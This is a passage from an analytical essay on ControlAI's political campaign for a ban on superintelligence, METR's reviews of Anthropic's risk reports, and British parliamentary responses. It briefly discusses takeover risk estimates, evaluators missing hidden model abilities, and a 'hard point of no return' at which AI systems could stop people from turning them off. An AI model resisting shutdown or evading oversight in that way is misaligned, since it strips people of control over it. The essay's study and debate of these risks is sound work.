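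Evaluators could try harder to find the hidden abilities, but a method that gets more out of a weak model will often work on a stronger one, so publishing it helps the companies. Alfour concludes that evals organisations either miss abilities and create unwarranted confidence, or help to draw them out. He had in mind METR, a non-profit that tests the most advanced models, and AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents use computers to pursue goals. He also faults both for not campaigning for a pause.

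Several readers doubted that models still had many hidden abilities. One argued that companies had already drawn out most of the easily reached ones through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Spending far more computing power on each question might reveal abilities that would otherwise arrive in 6 to 12 months, but at a much higher cost. Another reader cited SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems, on which Claude Opus 4 scored 67% with only a basic command-line tool and 74% with a better set-up. This reader said METR had worked hard to get more out of models on its own tests, but had gained less than it would have by waiting six months for the companies to improve their training.

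If that is right, both halves of Alfour's argument are weaker, because evaluators miss little and their efforts add little. It holds best for programming, where companies spend the most effort. One reader attributed many of the agents' mistakes in AI Village to poor tools and too little training on such tasks, and thought that much more work would close a large part of the gap. Models have also improved a lot since this exchange. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Some of them work at METR, so METR itself gives some support to the first half of Alfour's argument.

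METR's recent work on Anthropic is a better test of whether evaluators spread false confidence. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said that AI had sped up the company's research a good deal, though less than twofold. But a private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a figure above 2 plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

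The same day, METR published a larger study and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but didn't take part in the study, calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a simple extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that the study had led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. METR had already disagreed with Anthropic in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), where it objected that the company's February report overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it fully.

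So METR alarmed people when it found reason to, the opposite of what Alfour predicted. It relied partly on the company's own records of how fast its models were improving, an approach Alfour leaves out of his argument. An evaluator can use such records to learn that a model is dangerous without publishing a new way to make it more capable.

However, the public has to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other AI developers. This gives some support to the second half of Alfour's argument, since facts that help an evaluator judge the danger can also help a rival move faster.

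METR also depends on Anthropic for access. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of an October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. As Alfour would expect, this arrangement gives an evaluator a reason to stay on good terms with the company, but METR still published findings that Anthropic had played down in its own report. Alfour also complains that METR doesn't campaign for a pause, which is a separate objection that better evidence doesn't address.

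## What political strategy does he propose, and how well has it worked?

Alfour's alternative to testing models is to tell lawmakers, one at a time, that superintelligence could kill everyone, and to ask each to do something about it publicly. In his essay on the Spectre, he complains that most AI policy organisations worry about how to persuade politicians who have never heard the case.

### Attention, information, persuasion, action

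He describes political work as a pipeline with four steps: attention, information, persuasion and action. To get attention, ControlAI buys adverts to reach the public and sends cold emails to politicians. General readers then get information from texts such as *The Compendium*, and politicians get it from in-person briefings that explicitly mention extinction risk. Persuasion means getting people to care, and action means getting them to do something about it.

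By February 2026 ControlAI had put most of its effort into attention and information and was moving on to action. It mostly skipped persuasion, which Alfour calls the easiest step because lawmakers already care whether they and everyone else stay alive.

A reader replied that persuading people means convincing them that something is true, which often takes more than telling them. The reader wrote that Yudkowsky's book had been out for months and that many important people seemed to have read it without much changing. ControlAI's results give this objection some support. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author, reports that about 48.5% of the lawmakers who met ControlAI without already supporting it went on to sign its statement. That is impressive for a campaign that began with cold emails, but about half heard the briefing and didn't sign. People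 who accept a meeting are also probably more open to the idea than those who ignore the email.

Action is difficult because a single backbencher can't ban anything, so staff have to find something that each politician can do, such as asking a question, opening a debate or tabling an amendment. Alfour told a reader that he wants a sequence of public political acts that "respects basic deontology", with each act harder and more important than the last. He thinks campaigners should consider compromises only when they know that every politician has been informed.

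The Direct Institutional Plan is aimed at everyone with a part in making law, including civil servants and journalists. ControlAI drafts the policies, explains the danger from AI, and asks each person to take a public position.

### The first 112 supporters

When ControlAI began approaching British parliamentarians in late 2024, it had no contacts among them. In February 2026 Alfour reported that it had briefed more than 150 lawmakers and that 112 supported its campaign. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* asks Britain to "introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems" and declares that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security. It doesn't ask for a ban, and it mentions extinction only as something prominent scientists and company heads have warned of.

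The campaign also led to two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax opened the first by thanking ControlAI for helping with his speech. He asked the government to publicly recognise that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, prevent its development in Britain, and seek an international agreement to prohibit it.

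Three weeks later Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, asked what plans the government had for an international moratorium. In the exchange recorded in Hansard, speakers took the danger seriously but disagreed about the remedy. The Liberal Democrat Lord Strasburger said a moratorium and binding international rules were the only hope. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, said a moratorium was highly desirable but thought the United States would obstruct it while Donald Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko thought nobody could enforce a moratorium, and wanted ministers to consult on giving the AI Security Institute a legal right to test models.

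These speeches support Alfour's claim that politicians can hear about extinction without laughing. The sceptical peers mostly doubted that a ban would work, and a briefing on the danger does not settle that question.

The critic who defended incremental work found the results underwhelming. By his count, only 35 of the 112 supporters were MPs, out of 650 in the House of Commons. The rest were peers or members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. For comparison, 33 MPs had signed a motion that month about the harms of AI chatbots. He searched for statements by five randomly chosen MPs among the supporters and found only one, Ben Lake, talking about superintelligence. He added that the House of Lords has little power and debates several subjects every working day.

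Alfour answered that he hadn't written an impact report, and that ControlAI had proved the cautious experts wrong about what politicians would listen to. His reply is fair on that narrow point, but he had also told donors that the alternatives don't work, and the signatures don't show whether that is true.

Another reader distinguished fake political actions from real ones. The reader wrote that attention and information may be enough to get a signature on a vague statement, but a law that stops companies making a lot of money requires lawmakers to accept the underlying view of the world. Alfour replied that this was easy to say in hindsight, since the statements exist and the laws don't. He asked for a definition of "real" that meant more than "hard" or "not done yet", because it would help him design the next steps.

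### From signatures to a bill

By 5 May 2026 the campaign had 125 supporters, 93 of them in Westminster and split almost equally between the two houses. That makes about 46 MPs, or 7% of the Commons. lgonza's post compares this with eight other British campaigns, three of which appear here beside ControlAI:

| Campaign | Support from lawmakers | Time taken | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
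| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | about 3 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 246 parliamentarians | about 5.5 years | about 1–2 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 MPs | about 12 months | about 3–5 |
| The Big Ask (climate law) | 412 MPs, on a parliamentary motion | 3.5 years | about 10–20 |

The comparison favours ControlAI on speed, especially as the other campaigns covered subjects that politicians already knew. But both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and they acknowledge the conflict of interest. ControlAI also has yet to match The Big Ask, a Friends of the Earth campaign that won over 64% of MPs and led to the Climate Change Act of 2008.

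Alfour predicted in February that support would "only snowball", but growth slowed from nearly eight supporters a month for the first 112 to about five a month for the next 13. Fortune (2026) still reported "more than 125" at the end of July. However, the campaign has since asked for much more than a signature on its original statement.

In March a group of MPs tabled an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. In September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which ControlAI had written. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in the United Kingdom and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. It would also restrict earlier steps towards such systems and create criminal offences punishable by large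 fines or prison, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then signed a letter asking Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Signing a letter still commits a lawmaker to little, but this one called for a ban, and over three-quarters as many members of the two houses signed it as had signed the milder statement by May.

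Lake has also become more active. Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, reported that he planned to call for binding rules in a Commons debate on 26 October. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, reported that he would lead another on 19 November, and described it as the first on the subject in the main chamber. The critic had doubted that AI was a priority for Lake or any other MP. That doubt now looks harder to maintain about Lake and Sobel.

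No law has followed so far. The government declined to support Sobel's bill, and backbench bills rarely pass without government support. But Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers were "exploring" narrower measures on national security.

### The prime minister's warning

Burnham went further on 30 November. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out his principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He wants the G20 to reach an agreement in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency. His language is close to ControlAI's, but he does not call for a ban.

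It is hard to say how much of this ControlAI caused. It has briefed the prime minister's office, but lgonza's post counts about one documented meeting with a minister, against at least 530 for the AI industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025. When Burnham explained himself to MPs, he read from a letter he had just received from the AI Security Institute, which warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development (Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, credited many of the prime minister's principles to the committee's report. That report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of a power to stop dangerous systems. Recent events probably mattered as well. Burnham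 told MPs there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

The institute's letter fits poorly with Alfour's argument, which counts government testing bodies among the respectable alternatives to warning people plainly. The institute is one of those bodies, yet it wrote to the prime minister about a grave danger, and the prime minister repeated its words in public. Rather than the contest Alfour describes between the two approaches, the evidence seems to fit a division of labour in which campaigners get politicians to ask about superintelligence and evaluators give them something specific to say.

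### Do radical demands backfire?

The advisers who warned ControlAI about the Overton window had a serious argument. A campaigner who asks for something that sounds absurd may lose the chance to ask for anything else, and may embarrass allies with more modest aims. Small wins can also build on one another. For example, if Parliament gives the AI Security Institute the right to inspect models this year, the institute will have the staff and evidence to justify stronger rules later.

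But a radical demand can also make a moderate one look reasonable. Sociologists call both possibilities radical flank effects. In Britain, ministers rejected a ban while considering narrower rules, and former ministers publicly backed the ban. This doesn't prove that ControlAI helped the moderates, but it is hard to find signs of the harm its advisers feared.

The campaign's own history suggests that respectability matters more than Alfour acknowledges. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes how support became easier to win after the first 40 or 50 supporters. Those supporters introduced ControlAI's staff to colleagues, and MPs found it easier to get involved once they saw people they trusted doing so. This is similar to how an Overton window would shift. ControlAI also works incrementally, since it asked for regulation before it asked for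 a ban. It differs from the incrementalists in that it tells lawmakers about the risk of extinction at the first meeting.

In a 2026 post, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, the head of the French think tank CeSIA agrees with most of Alfour's diagnosis. The post argues that companies and governments aren't applying the safety measures researchers have already worked out, largely because the people in charge have never had a serious conversation about catastrophe. The post reports that of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI, 518 mentioned "cyber", 15 mentioned "superintelligence" and one mentioned "takeover". CeSIA's head also says the think tank removed the page about risks from its own website to look more institutional, and now considers that a mistake.

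To show what political will could achieve, the post cites estimates by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He tentatively put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world carries on roughly as it is, and 7% under a strong international agreement with a slowdown, though he has since estimated a smaller reduction. These are one person's guesses. The author runs an organisation that does this kind of advocacy and tells readers to discount the argument accordingly.

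But CeSIA's head is much less optimistic than Alfour about persuasion. The post cites research in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, one of the best methods known, shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. A single half-hour with a minister's chief of staff should therefore achieve almost nothing, and campaigners need many independent people to repeat the message. CeSIA's head also thinks it sometimes makes sense to be less blunt at a first meeting. If persuasion does depend on repetition, ControlAI's briefings are only a first step, and its supporters may be most valuable for what they go on to tell their colleagues.

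### The deepfakes campaign

ControlAI hasn't always been so direct. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, accused it of dishonesty over its deepfakes campaign. He said the campaign used cherry-picked statistics to make deepfakes seem a much bigger problem than they are. He also offered to argue that, extinction risk aside, substantial regulation of AI to prevent deepfakes wouldn't be worth it.

Alfour defended the campaign page as a plain-language version of real arguments. According to the page, anyone can make a deepfake from one photo or ten seconds of speech, and people use deepfakes for fraud, harassment and sexual abuse. The fuller case was in a separate report. He complained that Habryka had never sent him the counterargument, and asked for it.

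In the exchange, Habryka didn't identify a false sentence on the deepfakes page. But Alfour's own standard also rules out true statements that mislead people about what the speaker believes. Someone who saw only that page could easily have missed that its makers feared extinction more than deepfakes, and Alfour never directly answered Habryka's guess that he mostly wanted to slow AI down. He does now treat the campaign as a strategic mistake, and uses it to explain why ControlAI changed course.

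### Does public concern turn into action?

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). But CeSIA's head points out that few people name AI when pollsters ask for their main political priorities, though the number is rising fast.

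The midterm elections in November showed the same gap. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concluded that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reported that voters opposed data centres in nearly all of the 41 local measures CNBC counted. Opponents of the data centres talked about utility bills, water and air pollution, which a ban on superintelligence wouldn't necessarily address.

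This gives Alfour a reason to approach lawmakers directly, since they can act on a danger before it decides elections. In the United States, ControlAI had met 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 congressional offices by May. One employee in Canada had met 100 lawmakers, and several parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed. The group is also working in Germany. When Sobel introduced his bill, Senator Bernie Sanders was preparing an American one. Out-Law thought it was unlikely to make much progress in a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won both houses, and Transformer considers strong AI legislation much more likely. Trump would still have to sign it.

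### Why he is in a hurry

*AI Timelines and Points of no return* describes two ways governments could run out of time. At the hard point of no return, AI systems are powerful enough to stop people from turning them off. At the soft point, people no longer want to turn them off, because the economy, the armed forces or their love lives depend on them. Alfour thinks the soft point would be about as difficult to reverse and is likely to come first.

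One reader thought the soft point had already passed. Another mentioned GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew when it released GPT-5 and then restored for paying customers because people liked it. That was a company's decision about one product, and a government could still have overruled it. But a government that relies on AI for growth and defence would find such a decision much harder, so Alfour wants lawmakers to commit early.

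His pessimism also creates a problem for the strategy. Alfour finds it almost inconceivable that a country would now lead on this by itself, and if he is right, winning over British MPs won't achieve much. A reader suggested that Xi Jinping might decide to stop superintelligence and demand negotiations, or that mass unemployment might bring opponents of AI to power, though perhaps too late. Burnham's plan for the G20 suggests that Alfour was slightly too gloomy about leadership, but proposing an agreement is far easier for a government than acting alone.

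*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, which Alfour has posted on LessWrong, discusses who could act if the United States and China won't. His profile lists it without the "From Vitalik" or "From Anthony" label he gives to other people's work, which suggests he had a part in it but doesn't show how much of the proposal is his. Britain is an obvious candidate for a group of middle powers, and the September letter asked Burnham to build "a coalition of the willing". Its members could ban superintelligence at home and bargain together abroad, but they would still need some way to influence the United States and China, where most of the leading AI companies are based.
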